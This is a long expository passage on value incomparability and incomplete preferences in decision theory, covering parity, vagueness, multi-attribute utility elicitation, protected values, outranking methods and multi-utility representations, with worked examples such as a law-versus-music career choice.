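Even within these limits, the argument looks like a well-known fallacy, the sorites. Someone with £1 is not rich, and an extra pound never makes a person rich, so it seems to follow that someone with a million pounds is not rich. This reasoning goes wrong because "rich" has no sharp boundary. In *Heaps and Chains*, Luke Elson (2014) argues that the chaining argument fails whether or not "comparable with Mozart" has a sharp boundary. If the boundary is vague, it will seem that no small difference can cross it, just as it seems that no extra pound can make anyone rich, and we should trust the premise about small differences no more than the one about the pound. If the boundary is sharp, some small difference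 does cross it, and Chang has assumed the opposite without proving it.

Chang anticipated part of this worry by suggesting that "comparable" is not vague, since things are not more or less comparable as people are more or less bald. She did not regard this as decisive, and she also argued that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative". Elson replies that they need not be, because they could be definitely incomparable while some lesser sculptor in the series is a borderline case of comparability. He does not claim to have shown that parity is impossible, or even that the argument is certainly a sorites, since we do not know in advance that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, as we know that a millionaire is rich. Still, his objection seems to mean that the chaining argument gives a follower of Raz no new reason to change their view.

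Parity must then be attractive for some other reason. In *Hard Choices*, Chang explains it in terms of the differences between options. If a bowl of lemon sorbet tastes better than a saucer of mud, the difference has a size and favours the sorbet. If two desserts taste equally good, the difference is zero. The difference between the sorbet and a slice of apple pie is more than zero, since one is tart and refreshing and the other sweet and comforting, but it favours neither, so they are on a par. If they were incomparable, there would be no difference in tastiness between them, not even a zero one. Chang thinks a nonzero difference that favours neither option seems odd only because we model values on quantities such as length, which have no qualitative side.

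Derek Parfit illustrated a similar idea with judges who must award a literary prize to a novelist or to one of two poets. Neither the novelist nor the weaker poet is worse than the other, but it doesn't follow that the stronger poet is better than the novelist. Parfit concluded that such comparisons are imprecise, and he called the novelist and the weaker poet roughly equal. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, agrees that we often cannot measure differences in value in units, but argues that this rough equality is not a form of equality. If two things are equal, whatever is better than one is better than the other, and Parfit designed his example to break that rule. She therefore thinks he should accept a fourth relation.

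It is less clear whether parity differs from incomparability in practice. Chang says options on a par are in the same neighbourhood of value, which fits the fact that the graduate would take the legal career at ten times the salary. But Raz can say that the careers become comparable at that salary. Options that remain unranked even after one of them is enormously improved would be harder to place in one neighbourhood, and *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* explores such cases. Chang also thinks people may respond differently to parity, because someone whose options are on a par can give herself a new reason for one of them by committing to it.

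### Vagueness

John Broome thinks that we need neither incomparability nor a fourth relation. He likens "better than" to "redder than", using the example of a reddish orange and a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. The colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and those near the purple end are definitely not. It is indeterminate whether some colours in between are redder. Broome thinks this is because "redder than" has several acceptable precise meanings, which he calls sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on all sharpenings, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others.

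We can treat "better career" in the same way. One sharpening might give more weight to security, so that law is better than music, and another might give more weight to artistic expression, so that music is better. The two sharpenings may still give opposite rankings after a small rise in pay. If so, the premises that neither A nor B is better and that A+ is not better than B are not true, and they seem true only because it would also be wrong to assert that A is better than B, or that A+ is. *The small improvement argument* (2008) likewise concludes that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Raz accepts that values can be indeterminate in this way because language is, but he regards incomparability as something else.

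Broome went further and argued that vagueness and incomparability cannot coexist. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, reconstructs Broome's argument with banking jobs and a job in philosophy, but it works equally well with law and music. The musical career stays fixed while the legal salary varies. At $10,000 a year law is clearly worse, and at $1 million it is clearly better. Suppose that for some salaries in between, law is definitely incomparable with music.

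1. No exact salary marks the point at which law stops being incomparable with music and becomes better, so some salaries are borderline.
2. At a borderline salary, law is definitely not worse than music, but it is indeterminate whether it is better.
3. If y is definitely not better than x, and it is not definitely false that x is better than y, then x is definitely better than y. Broome calls this the collapsing principle and applies it to every comparative, not just "better".
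4. So law is definitely better at the borderline salary, and the salary is not borderline after all.

The range of incomparable careers would therefore need a sharp boundary. Broome found that incredible and concluded that there is no such range. The argument also counts against parity, since options on a par are also definitely not better, worse or equal.

Broome's argument depends on the collapsing principle, which has some intuitive appeal. If law may count as better than music, and music is definitely not better than law, then law has an advantage that seems enough to make it better. Erik Carlson challenged this in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004). He imagined two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are evenly matched except that Alf is slightly better at rhetoric, and supposed that it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. Beth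 is then definitely not better than Alf, yet it doesn't seem definite that Alf is better. Broome replied that the collapsing principle rules out this kind of indeterminacy, and that Carlson had assumed it was possible without showing that it is.

Elson found a counterexample that this reply doesn't work against. He would rather spend his holidays in a large country than in one that isn't large, but he doesn't otherwise care about size. Suppose that China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, France is a borderline case, and the three are otherwise equally good places for him to visit. Ireland is definitely not better than France, and it is indeterminate whether France is better than Ireland. By the collapsing principle, France is definitely better, so France is definitely large. But France is also definitely not better than China, and it is indeterminate whether China is better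 than France. By the same principle, China is definitely better, so France is definitely not large. Supposing that France is a borderline case is therefore enough to produce a contradiction.

Broome accepts the counterexample in his chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, though he calls it contrived and thinks the principle may still hold in common cases. Carlson and others have proposed a weaker principle, that the option that is ahead must be better or equally good. Elson's example does not refute this principle, which would still rule out definite incomparability, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it. *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) shows how to add vagueness to a formal model that allows several kinds of incommensurability. Broome's original argument therefore does not prove that vagueness and incomparability cannot coexist.

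The vagueness view may still be right, and Elson defends it without the collapsing principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*. Broome himself now defends it by arguing that these comparisons seem to change gradually. Suppose the salary at which law becomes better than music ranges from $80,000 to $200,000, depending on the sharpening. Law is then better on a few sharpenings at $100,000 and on most at $180,000, so it comes closer to being better as the salary rises. If law were definitely incomparable with music throughout this range, it would be just as definitely not better at $180,000 as at $100,000. Broome admits that his opponents might explain the gradual change another way, but they would need extra assumptions.

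Chang objects that we cannot settle hard comparisons in the way we settle borderline cases. Suppose Jack and Jill must each classify Herbert, who is borderline bald, as bald or not bald. They know all about his hair, and the result has no consequences. Jack may as well toss a coin, and if Jill classifies Herbert differently, they do not really disagree. But if Jack says that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill denies it, they do disagree. Each can give arguments, and tossing a coin would not settle the question.

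A defender of vagueness could reply that people keep arguing about such questions because the answers matter to them, and may do so even when there is no answer to find. Chang thinks the contrast remains in trivial cases, such as which of two china patterns is prettier. If "prettier" is vague in a different way from "bald", she says, her opponents must explain the difference. Her objection is strong against the idea that the graduate is only unsure how to use a word, but weaker against the idea that several ways of weighing security against music are acceptable and nothing makes one of them correct. Chang replies that people also argue about the weights, but they can do that even if there is no single right answer.

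### From value to preference

Completeness is an axiom about preferences, and the graduate's preferences may not match the facts about value. So none of these accounts of value is enough to determine whether she should satisfy the axiom. We also need a view about which preferences are appropriate to which values.

Wlodek Rabinowicz has developed one, which Andersson and Herlitz summarise. On his view, law is better than music if rationality requires us to prefer it, and the two are on a par if rationality permits us to prefer either. The graduate could prefer law, prefer music, be indifferent, or have a gap. Rationality must permit at least one of these four attitudes and could permit any combination of them, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations between the careers.

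On this account, if the graduate can rationally prefer law and can also rationally prefer music, neither career is better. Whether she can also rationally have a gap is a separate question. If she can, she may leave her preferences incomplete. If she can't, she must form a preference, even though neither preference would be a mistake. And if a gap were the only rational attitude, complete preferences over this pair would be irrational. Even if the small-improvement argument succeeds, it doesn't show which of these is the case.

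If a person's preferences should follow the facts about value, the four explanations have different consequences for the axiom. If Regan is right that we are merely ignorant, a fully informed person would have complete preferences, and completeness would be a reasonable ideal for the rest of us. Raz's view implies that even a fully informed person's preferences would have gaps. No function that gives each career a single number could then represent how good the careers are.

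Parity has the same consequence for such functions, and Chang concludes that standard decision theory leaves out an attitude other than preferring law, preferring music or being indifferent. In her view, allowing for missing comparisons would not be enough, because parity is itself a comparison. *Parity, interval value, and choice* contains a proof that giving each career a range of values instead of a single number cannot represent parity either.

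Suppose "better" is vague, and each sharpening, or way of making it precise, ranks all the careers. On every sharpening, either law is at least as good as music or music is at least as good as law. The same holds for any other pair of careers, so the ranking of careers by value is definitely complete. Yet neither law nor music is definitely at least as good as the other. If each of these rankings has a utility function, the graduate will have many functions to choose from, and no fact about value will determine which one is correct.

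## Can many goals be measured on one scale?

When someone finds many ways of weighing her goals acceptable, decision analysts, who advise people and organisations on difficult choices, ask her questions until her answers pick out one. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), explained how a "confused decision maker" can examine his feelings and settle trade-offs between objectives, even ones they called incommensurable. Their method, multi-attribute utility, scores each option on several goals and uses the decision maker's trade-offs to combine the scores into one number. If it works, goals don't need a common unit beforehand, because the trade-offs provide one.

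Suppose a woman has two job offers and cares only about salary and free time. The jobs open to her pay between $40,000 and $90,000 a year and leave between 10 and 40 free hours a week. We score the worst level of each attribute as 0 and the best as 1, with equal steps in between. Job P pays $85,000 and leaves 16 free hours, so it scores 0.9 on salary and 0.2 on free time. Job Q pays $60,000 and leaves 34 free hours, so it scores 0.4 and 0.8. If salary has weight k and free time has weight 1 − k, then

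U(P) = 0.9k + 0.2(1 − k) = 0.2 + 0.7k

U(Q) = 0.4k + 0.8(1 − k) = 0.8 − 0.4k

and P wins only if k exceeds 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545. We can also put this in terms of money. P pays $25,000 more and Q leaves 18 more free hours a week, so she should take Q if an extra weekly hour is worth more than about $1,389 a year to her, or $27 each time.

The equal steps are a simplification, since a rise of $10,000 may matter more to her at $40,000 than at $80,000. An analyst would normally work out a separate utility function for each attribute first. *Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Abdellaoui and Gonzales, 2013) illustrates the advantage of this with a computer buyer, who can easily compare two machines that differ only in brand but will struggle if they also differ in processor, screen, memory and price.

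### When scores can be added

If we add the scores, we assume that a rise in salary is worth the same however much free time she has. This may be false, so analysts check whether her preferences meet independence conditions. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney 1975) defines the two main ones.

A pair of attributes is *preferentially independent* of the others if preferences among combinations of the two do not depend on the levels at which we fix the others. Suppose the woman also cares about her commute. Salary and free time are preferentially independent of it if she would give up the same amount of pay for an extra free hour whether the commute took ten minutes or ninety. If a longer commute would make her give up more pay for that hour, the condition fails.

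An attribute is *utility independent* of the others if a person's preferences among lotteries over it, with the others held fixed, do not depend on what those fixed levels are. To test whether salary is utility independent of free time, an analyst can ask a job seeker what guaranteed salary would be exactly as good as an even chance of $40,000 or $90,000. If she says $60,000 when she has 10 free hours a week, she should give roughly the same answer when she has 25 or 40.

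If each of two attributes is utility independent of the other, the utility function must have the form

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + ck₁k₂u₁u₂, where k₁ + k₂ + ck₁k₂ = 1.

Here u₁ and u₂ are the scores on the two attributes, k₁ and k₂ are positive scaling constants, and c measures how the attributes interact. If c is 0, we have the additive form used for P and Q, with weights that sum to 1. If not, we have the multiplicative form, so called because the same equation can be written as

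1 + cu = (1 + ck₁u₁)(1 + ck₂u₂).

For three or more attributes, Keeney gives a theorem that requires less than one might expect. It is enough that one attribute is utility independent of all the others, and that each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest. The utility function is then additive if the k's sum to 1:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ.

Otherwise it is multiplicative:

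1 + cu = (1 + ck₁u₁)(1 + ck₂u₂) … (1 + ckₙuₙ).

The analyst can find out which form applies by offering two coin-flip gambles. In the first, heads brings the highest salary with the most free time, and tails brings the lowest salary with the least. In the second, heads brings the highest salary with the least free time, and tails brings the lowest salary with the most. Both gambles give her the same chance of each salary and each amount of free time. If she is indifferent between the two gambles in every such pair, whatever the levels of salary and free time, her preferences satisfy *additive independence* and the additive form is correct. She might instead prefer the first gamble because money is worth more to her when she has time to spend it, in which case c is positive, or the second because it guarantees her one good thing, in which case c is negative.

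This can reverse a close decision. With additive weights of 5/9 on salary and 4/9 on free time, P beats Q by 0.589 to 0.578. Now suppose that the two attributes reinforce each other, with k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 0.4. These weights have the same 5:4 ratio, but c must be 0.5 for the best possible job to have a utility of 1. Q then wins by 0.552 to 0.548 because it balances money and time better.

Keeney thinks these forms can be good approximations even when the conditions do not hold exactly. If a condition clearly fails, an analyst can sometimes redefine the attributes. Keeney did this at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering consultancies, and described it in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975). One of the firm's twelve attributes was its ability to attract investment from shareholders, who all had to be senior staff. The planning committee dropped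 this attribute because it overlapped with retained earnings and pay.

### Asking for the weights

The analyst can find k by asking about swings from the worst level of an attribute to the best. The woman imagines a job with the lowest salary and the least free time, and says which of the two she would rather raise to its best level. Suppose she chooses salary. The analyst gives that swing 100 points and asks how many points the swing in free time deserves. If she says 80, then k = 100/(100 + 80), or about 0.556, and she should take P. If she says 90, then k is about 0.526 and she should take Q.

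k₁ is the utility of a job with the best salary and the worst free time, so she could also find it with a gamble, as the traveller did for Bangkok. The gamble would be between a job that is best on both attributes and one that is worst on both.

The right weight for salary depends on the range of salaries being compared, so it can't be set by asking how "important" salary is. Suppose the two swings matter equally to her, so that k = 0.5. If the top salary were $140,000 instead of $90,000, the salary swing would be twice as large. It would also be worth twice as much, assuming equal raises are worth the same, so k would have to rise to 2/3. Woodward-Clyde's planners overlooked this in 1972 when they gave retained earnings a weight of 0.12 and base pay 0.09 without explicitly considering how far either could vary. Keeney lists this among the shortcomings of their work. Baron (1997), in *Biases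 in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, notes that people often judge value by a notion of importance that ignores how much of the good is at stake.

Suppose the woman thinks hard and can say only that k lies between 0.4 and 0.7. An extra free hour each week is then worth between $714 and $2,500 a year to her. The table adds a third job, R, which pays $65,000 and leaves 19 free hours, so it scores 0.5 for pay and 0.3 for free time.

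| Weight on salary | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 0.545 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

She neither ranks P and Q nor is indifferent between them, since another $1,000 a year for P would leave Q ahead at the lower weight and P ahead at the higher one. This is a preferential gap, and the formula cannot resolve it. The independence conditions determine how to combine the scores once she has a weight, but she can give an exact weight only if she is indifferent between money and time at some exact rate. The method therefore cannot make her preferences complete, because it assumes that they already are.

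She can still rule out R, even though it pays more than Q and leaves more free time than P, because it scores lower than both at every weight in her range. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes "robust" methods that work like this. An analyst considers every model that fits what the decision maker has said so far, and separates the conclusions that hold in all of them from those that hold only in some.

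### Does elicitation create the trade-offs?

A decision analyst can reply that the interview is meant to make the woman's preferences complete. She may never have considered what an hour is worth to her. If the analyst asks whether she would pay someone $27 an hour to do her housework, she may find she has a firm answer, and a few more such questions may narrow her range until it no longer includes 0.545. Baron and Leshner's view of values in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000) supports this reply. They think people construct their values through reflection, much as they construct concepts, so even if she has no ready answer, she may still be able to form one.

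Keeney had some success with such interviews. He questioned the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about running short and letting blood expire. Her answers passed the tests for utility independence, and the resulting function seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well. At Woodward-Clyde, he and a colleague used utility functions mainly to help executives discuss the firm's aims and see where they disagreed. These discussions could help an executive even if his answers were rough.

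Another case in Keeney's survey supports the reply less than it seems to. Two researchers fitted utility functions to twenty US Air Force pilots' judgments about the safety of landing with different cloud ceilings, visibility and remaining fuel. They compared the functions with each pilot's choices between forty pairs of situations and were satisfied with the results. But the pilots were judging everything by its contribution to a safe landing, much as a chess player judges a pawn and a tempo by their contribution to winning. A person weighing salary against free time may have no further goal by which to compare them.

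Another problem is that people give different answers to questions that should be equivalent. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues about two programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean the beach completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean it partially for $250,000. When 104 people chose between the programmes directly, 48% picked the complete clean-up. Another 170 people instead filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. If these people had a fixed trade-off between money and clean sand, the format of the question should not have mattered so much.

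An analyst can ask both kinds of question, point out the conflict, and let the client revise her answers until they are consistent. She may sincerely endorse the result, but she might have endorsed a different weight if the analyst had begun with another question, and in a close case like P and Q that could change which job she chooses. So elicitation can show that she can fill the gaps in her preferences consistently, which is enough to meet Jeffrey's weaker requirement. It gives her no reason to think that she had a complete ranking before the interview, or that it would have been irrational to stop at a range of weights.

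### A complete ranking without a scale

Even someone who can rank every option may have no utility function. For example, an official might prefer whichever conservation plan preserves more forest, and choose the cheaper plan only if two preserve exactly the same area. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then, if the first letters match, by the second. The official's preferences are complete and transitive, and she is indifferent between two plans only if they match in both area and cost.

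If the area of forest can take any value in some range, no function that assigns real numbers to plans represents this ranking. Suppose some function u did.

1. For any area f, she prefers f with a dollar saved to f with nothing saved. So u(f, 1) is greater than u(f, 0), and there is an interval between them on the number line.
2. If g is a larger area than f, she prefers g with nothing saved to f with a dollar saved. So the interval for g lies entirely above the interval for f.
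3. Every interval contains a fraction, and since the intervals do not overlap, each area has a different one.
4. There would then be at least as many fractions as areas. But there are more real numbers in any range than there are fractions, so u cannot exist.

Completeness is therefore necessary for a single numerical scale but not sufficient. The woman with two job offers lacks a scale because she cannot say whether P is better than Q. The official always knows which plan she prefers, but she lacks a scale too, because to her no amount of money makes up for losing even a little forest.

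She could use a single number if she measured forest only in whole acres. A plan that preserves *a* acres and saves *m* dollars could have a utility of *a* + *m*/(*m* + 1). The second term never reaches 1, so no amount of money outweighs an acre. But this function represents her preferences only when the outcomes are certain. Preserving ten acres and saving nothing has a utility of 10. Saving a dollar as well raises this to 10.5, and losing an acre while saving the dollar gives 9.5. If she maximised expected utility, she would accept a 49% chance of losing an acre to save a dollar. Any other choice of numbers would also make her accept some risk to the forest for money. If she refuses however small the risk, her preferences violate the continuity axiom and have no expected-utility representation, even though they are complete.

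### Values people refuse to trade

Some people say that no benefit could justify cutting down an old-growth forest. In *Protected Values*, the psychologists Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that such views express absolute rules about actions rather than judgments about consequences. In five studies, resistance to trade-offs was associated with insensitivity to quantity, a sense of moral obligation, anger at the idea of a trade-off, and wishful denial that one is needed.

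This makes people with protected values different from the official, who would gladly cut down a small forest to save a larger one because more forest would be left. According to Baron and Leshner, people with a protected value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, and they are less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several. They also think they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would make no difference. A utility function over outcomes would fail to capture much of this, even if it assigned forests a very high value.

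*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) connects such refusals to Raz's view of marriage and money, and describes the attitude as "to compare is to destroy". In two experiments, trade-offs that put a price on sacred values provoked moral outrage and "moral cleansing", which means acting to reaffirm the value.

None of this is yet evidence of a preferential gap. A person who angrily refuses to sell her vote seems to clearly prefer keeping it. Hanselmann and Tanner suggest in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that sacred values can even make decisions easier, because people exclude them from trade-offs. The graduate's difficulty with law and music is different because she is willing to weigh them and still cannot rank them.

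Refusals also soften under questioning. In the first of Baron and Leshner's seven experiments, fifty students considered thirteen acts, such as felling an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. In 57% of their answers, they called the act unacceptable however great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that might justify it. They could do so for about half of these refusals, but withdrew only about a tenth. A later experiment was better controlled because the researchers challenged some participants on only half of the items. The share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% on those items and hardly changed on the others.

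Conflicts between protected values did not leave people unable to choose either. When participants had to imagine cutting one of two government programmes that they had wanted to protect, in 66% of cases they did not think cutting either one would be wrong. Another experiment asked whether regulators should approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, drive a wild plant to extinction. Even in cases where participants had ruled out accepting any harm, they approved the wheat 43% of the time if its benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, but only 7.5% of the time if the chance of harm was one in ten. Someone with lexicographic preferences would have refused in both cases, although Baron and Leshner recognise that people may treat a tiny probability as zero.

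Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That description seems too strong for their first experiment, in which people maintained most of their refusals. Tetlock (2003) gives it some support in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reporting that people often accept a trade-off they had considered taboo once someone presents it as routine or as a tragic choice. But giving up an absolute refusal is only a small step towards a complete ranking. A student who admits that a cure for malaria would justify felling a forest has not said how many dollars an acre is worth. Baron and Leshner suggest asking people about small harms and extrapolating to larger ones, but leave open whether people would accept the results.

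### Methods that allow "incomparable"

Another school of decision analysis does not require a ranking of every pair. Its best-known methods are the ELECTRE family, whose principles Bernard Roy explains in *The Outranking Approach and the Foundations of ELECTRE Methods* (1991). An analyst using them compares options two at a time. One option outranks another if there are enough reasons to consider it at least as good and no decisive reason not to. If neither outranks the other, the analyst treats them as incomparable.

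Cailloux and Destercke give a much simplified version of one of these methods, ELECTRE III. To apply it to the two careers, suppose the graduate scores each on pay, security and artistic expression. Law scores (1, 1, 0) and music scores (0, 0, 2). One career outranks another if it does at least as well on two of the three criteria, unless it falls behind by 2 or more on the remaining one. Law does better on pay and security, but it doesn't outrank music because it falls behind by 2 on artistic expression. Music doesn't outrank law because it does better on only one criterion. So neither outranks the other, although the scores are complete and exact. In the robust methods, by contrast, an analyst could fill in the missing comparisons by learning more about the client's preferences.

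A slight rise in the lawyer's pay leaves this verdict unchanged, as it should if the graduate has a preferential gap. But the simplified rule handles other comparisons badly. It treats better-paid law and ordinary law as equally good, because they tie on two criteria and therefore outrank each other. It also lets no salary overcome the veto, even though the graduate would probably choose law at ten times the pay.

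Outranking can also produce cycles. Suppose three jobs score (1, 0, 0.5), (0.5, 1, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1) on three criteria, and no deficit is large enough for a veto. The first beats the second on two criteria, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. Denis Bouyssou notes that outranking relations are in general neither transitive nor complete, so an analyst needs a further procedure to turn them into a recommendation. This is a serious drawback for someone who wanted only to avoid forced comparisons, because transitivity is much harder to give up than completeness.

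The analyst must also choose exact thresholds. If a veto required a deficit of 2.5 instead of 2, law would outrank music. The graduate may find it as hard to set a veto threshold as to say how much artistic expression to give up for a given gain in security.

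## How can an agent without a complete ranking be modelled?

Decision theorists have also tried dropping only completeness from the expected-utility axioms, so that an agent need not invent weights or thresholds. The theory's founders considered doing this. As McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it "very dubious" that completeness was an appropriate or even a convenient idealisation. They imagined a theory in which utility was a list of numbers instead of a single number, but did not develop it. Savage was also tempted, though he expected the idea to be "a blind alley". Yang Liu quotes him as saying that incomparable acts might express feelings of indecision that "we may be reluctant to identify with indifference".

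The mathematician Robert Aumann thought that completeness was harder to defend than the other axioms. He wrote that all of them describe real life inaccurately, but that completeness is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in Lederman 2023). His *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) therefore develops a theory like von Neumann and Morgenstern's but without that axiom.

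### Aumann's one-way utility

Aumann's theory gives the agent a utility function that agrees with her preferences in one direction:

if X ≻ Y, then EU(X) > EU(Y);

if X ~ Y, then EU(X) = EU(Y).

The converses also hold in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but they may fail here. When X has a higher expected utility than Y, the agent may either prefer X or have a preferential gap between the two. For example, the graduate prefers better-paid law (A+) to ordinary law (A), but has no preference between either of them and music (B). A function that gives 10 to A and 11 to A+ can give 9, 10.5 or 12 to B and still be consistent with her preferences.

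We can safely use this function to advise her. If she chooses the option with the highest expected utility, she will never pass over one she prefers, because that one would have a higher number. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, regards this as the main merit of Aumann's approach. But we cannot infer her preferences from the function. If B gets 9, then A+ is above both A and B, and we cannot tell from the numbers that she prefers it only to A. An economist who used this function to predict her choices would expect her to always take the better-paid legal job over music, although she might well choose music.

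We can recover more by trying many one-way functions. Evren credits Aumann with showing that, in the set of all mixtures of a finite list of lotteries, if the agent prefers nothing to a given lottery in it, then some one-way function gives that lottery the highest value in the set. But in a 1964 correction to his paper, Aumann stated that one of its theorems was false and holds only under further conditions, such as a stronger form of continuity.

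### The multi-utility theorem

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use a set of functions that captures the agent's preferences exactly. They keep transitivity and independence, and they assume that every lottery is at least as good as itself. They also keep a version of continuity that does not require a point of exact indifference. In this version, if one sequence of lotteries approaches X, another approaches Y, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then X ≽ Y. The set of prizes must be a compact metric space. Any finite set qualifies, and so do some infinite ones, such as all sums of money from $0 to $1 million.

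An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that

X ≽ Y exactly when EUᵤ(X) ≥ EUᵤ(Y) for every u in U.

Here EUᵤ is expected utility calculated with the function u, and the set U is a multi-utility representation. The agent prefers X to Y if X has at least as much expected utility as Y on every function in U and more on at least one. She is indifferent if they tie on every function, and she has a preferential gap if X does better on one function and Y does better on another. If U contains only one function, gaps are impossible and the model reduces to ordinary expected utility.

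*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) describes the geometry behind results of this kind. By independence, whether X is at least as good as Y depends only on how much probability each prize gains or loses in the shift from Y to X. If the traveller welcomes a shift of 10% from Amsterdam to Cardiff in one lottery, she welcomes it in every lottery where it is possible. Any positive multiple of a welcome shift is also welcome, and so is the sum of two welcome shifts, so the welcome shifts form a cone in the space of all shifts. If this cone is closed, it can be defined by flat boundaries, each corresponding to a utility function on which no welcome shift lowers expected utility. If her preferences are complete, she welcomes every shift or its reverse. Unless she is indifferent between everything, the cone then fills exactly half the space, and one boundary is enough.

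More than one set of utility functions can represent her preferences. Suppose again that Cardiff is worth 1 and Amsterdam 0, and that Bangkok's utility could be anything from 0.6 to 0.85. Two functions, one with Bangkok at 0.6 and the other at 0.85, represent her preferences. So does the set of all functions with Bangkok in this range, because a lottery that does at least as well as another at both ends also does so in between. But extending the range to 0.9 would create a gap where she now has a preference. In general, two sets represent the same preferences if and only if they become identical once we add to each all constant functions, then all weighted sums with non-negative weights, and then all limits of these sums.

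We can now represent the graduate's preferences with two functions. Suppose that u gives more weight to security and v to artistic expression.

| Option | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Law (A) | 10 | 5 |
| Music (B) | 5 | 10 |
| Better-paid law (A+) | 11 | 6 |

Law scores 10 to music's 5 on u, but 5 to music's 10 on v, so she has no preference between them. She prefers A+ to A because it scores higher on both functions. But A+ is still ahead of music only on u, by 11 to 5, and behind on v, by 6 to 10, so she has no preference between A+ and music either. If each further raise of the same size adds 1 to both functions, four more bring law to (15, 10), and she then prefers it to music.

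She can't rank law against music by adding their values under u and v. Both totals are 15, but each function has its own arbitrary unit. Doubling every number under u would leave her preferences the same, yet law's total would become 25 and music's 20. To compare totals, she would need a rate of exchange between u and v, which she lacks for the same reason that she lacks an exact weight for security.

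We can naturally think of the functions as members of a committee that must agree before she prefers anything. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, suggest instead that a set of utility functions can reflect a lack of confidence in her tastes, perhaps because she has not had time to think them through. A follower of Broome could treat each function as one way of making "better career" precise. Raz could use the same set without supposing that anything is left to settle. The theorem is compatible with all of these views, so we cannot use it to choose between them.

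Some agents satisfy similar axioms but have no such representation. McCarthy and colleagues show that this can happen with transitivity, independence and a standard continuity condition when the space has uncountably many dimensions. A choice between two careers can be modelled without such a space.

### Unsettled tastes and imprecise beliefs

The graduate's gap comes from unsettled tastes, but a gap can also come from imprecise beliefs. Suppose an investor is offered a share that pays $100 if a regulator approves a new drug and nothing otherwise. The stakes are small for her and she simply wants more money, so we can measure her utility in dollars. But she can say only that the chance of approval is between 40% and 60%. The share's expected payoff is then between $40 and $60, so she has a gap between the share and $50 in cash, and the gap remains if the cash is raised to $51.

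In 1986, the economist Truman Bewley modelled an agent without a complete ranking using one utility function and a set of probability functions. The agent prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, use the common name "Knightian uncertainty" for this combination of complete values and incomplete beliefs. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainties without them.

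Bewley added the rule that an agent with a gap in her ranking keeps the status quo unless she prefers some alternative to it. If the investor owns no share and the price is $55, her expected gain from buying is between −$15 and $5, so she does not buy. If she already owns one, her expected gain from selling at $55 is between −$5 and $15, so she does not sell. She buys only below $40 and sells only above $60, whereas someone sure of a 50% chance would buy at any price below $50 and sell at any price above it. Bewley's model therefore predicts that two people with the same beliefs and tastes may act differently at the same price because one already owns the share. Experimenters have since tested this prediction.

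This inertia increases as preferences become less complete. In *Comparative Incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø (2022) show in a simple portfolio problem that an investor with less complete preferences responds less to price changes and might hold a wider range of portfolios. But Bewley's rule is a further assumption about what the investor will do, because at $55 her preferences allow her either to trade or not. The rule is also of little use for the graduate, who does not yet have either career to stay in.

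Karni and Vierø also explain how to measure the two kinds of incompleteness separately. For beliefs, we compare a bet on the drug with a lottery that has the same prizes and known odds. If the investor has no preference when the lottery's chance of winning is between 40% and 60%, the measure is the width of that range, 0.2. Her attitude to money can't cause the range because the prizes are the same. For tastes, we compare a lottery with known odds with various sums of cash. If she has no preference between a coin flip for $100 and any sum from $35 to $48, the measure is $13. Imprecise beliefs can't cause this range because she knows the odds.

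Real decisions often involve indecision about both tastes and beliefs. In an example from Karni and Vierø, a patient must choose between a treatment expected to add 20 years of life at 70% quality and one expected to add 15 years at 90% quality. Even if she accepts these forecasts, she may be unsure how to trade length of life for quality. She may also doubt the forecasts. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls these "indecisiveness in tastes" and "indecisiveness in beliefs". We can model both with a set of pairs, each made up of a probability function and a utility function. She prefers a treatment only if it has higher expected utility under every pair.

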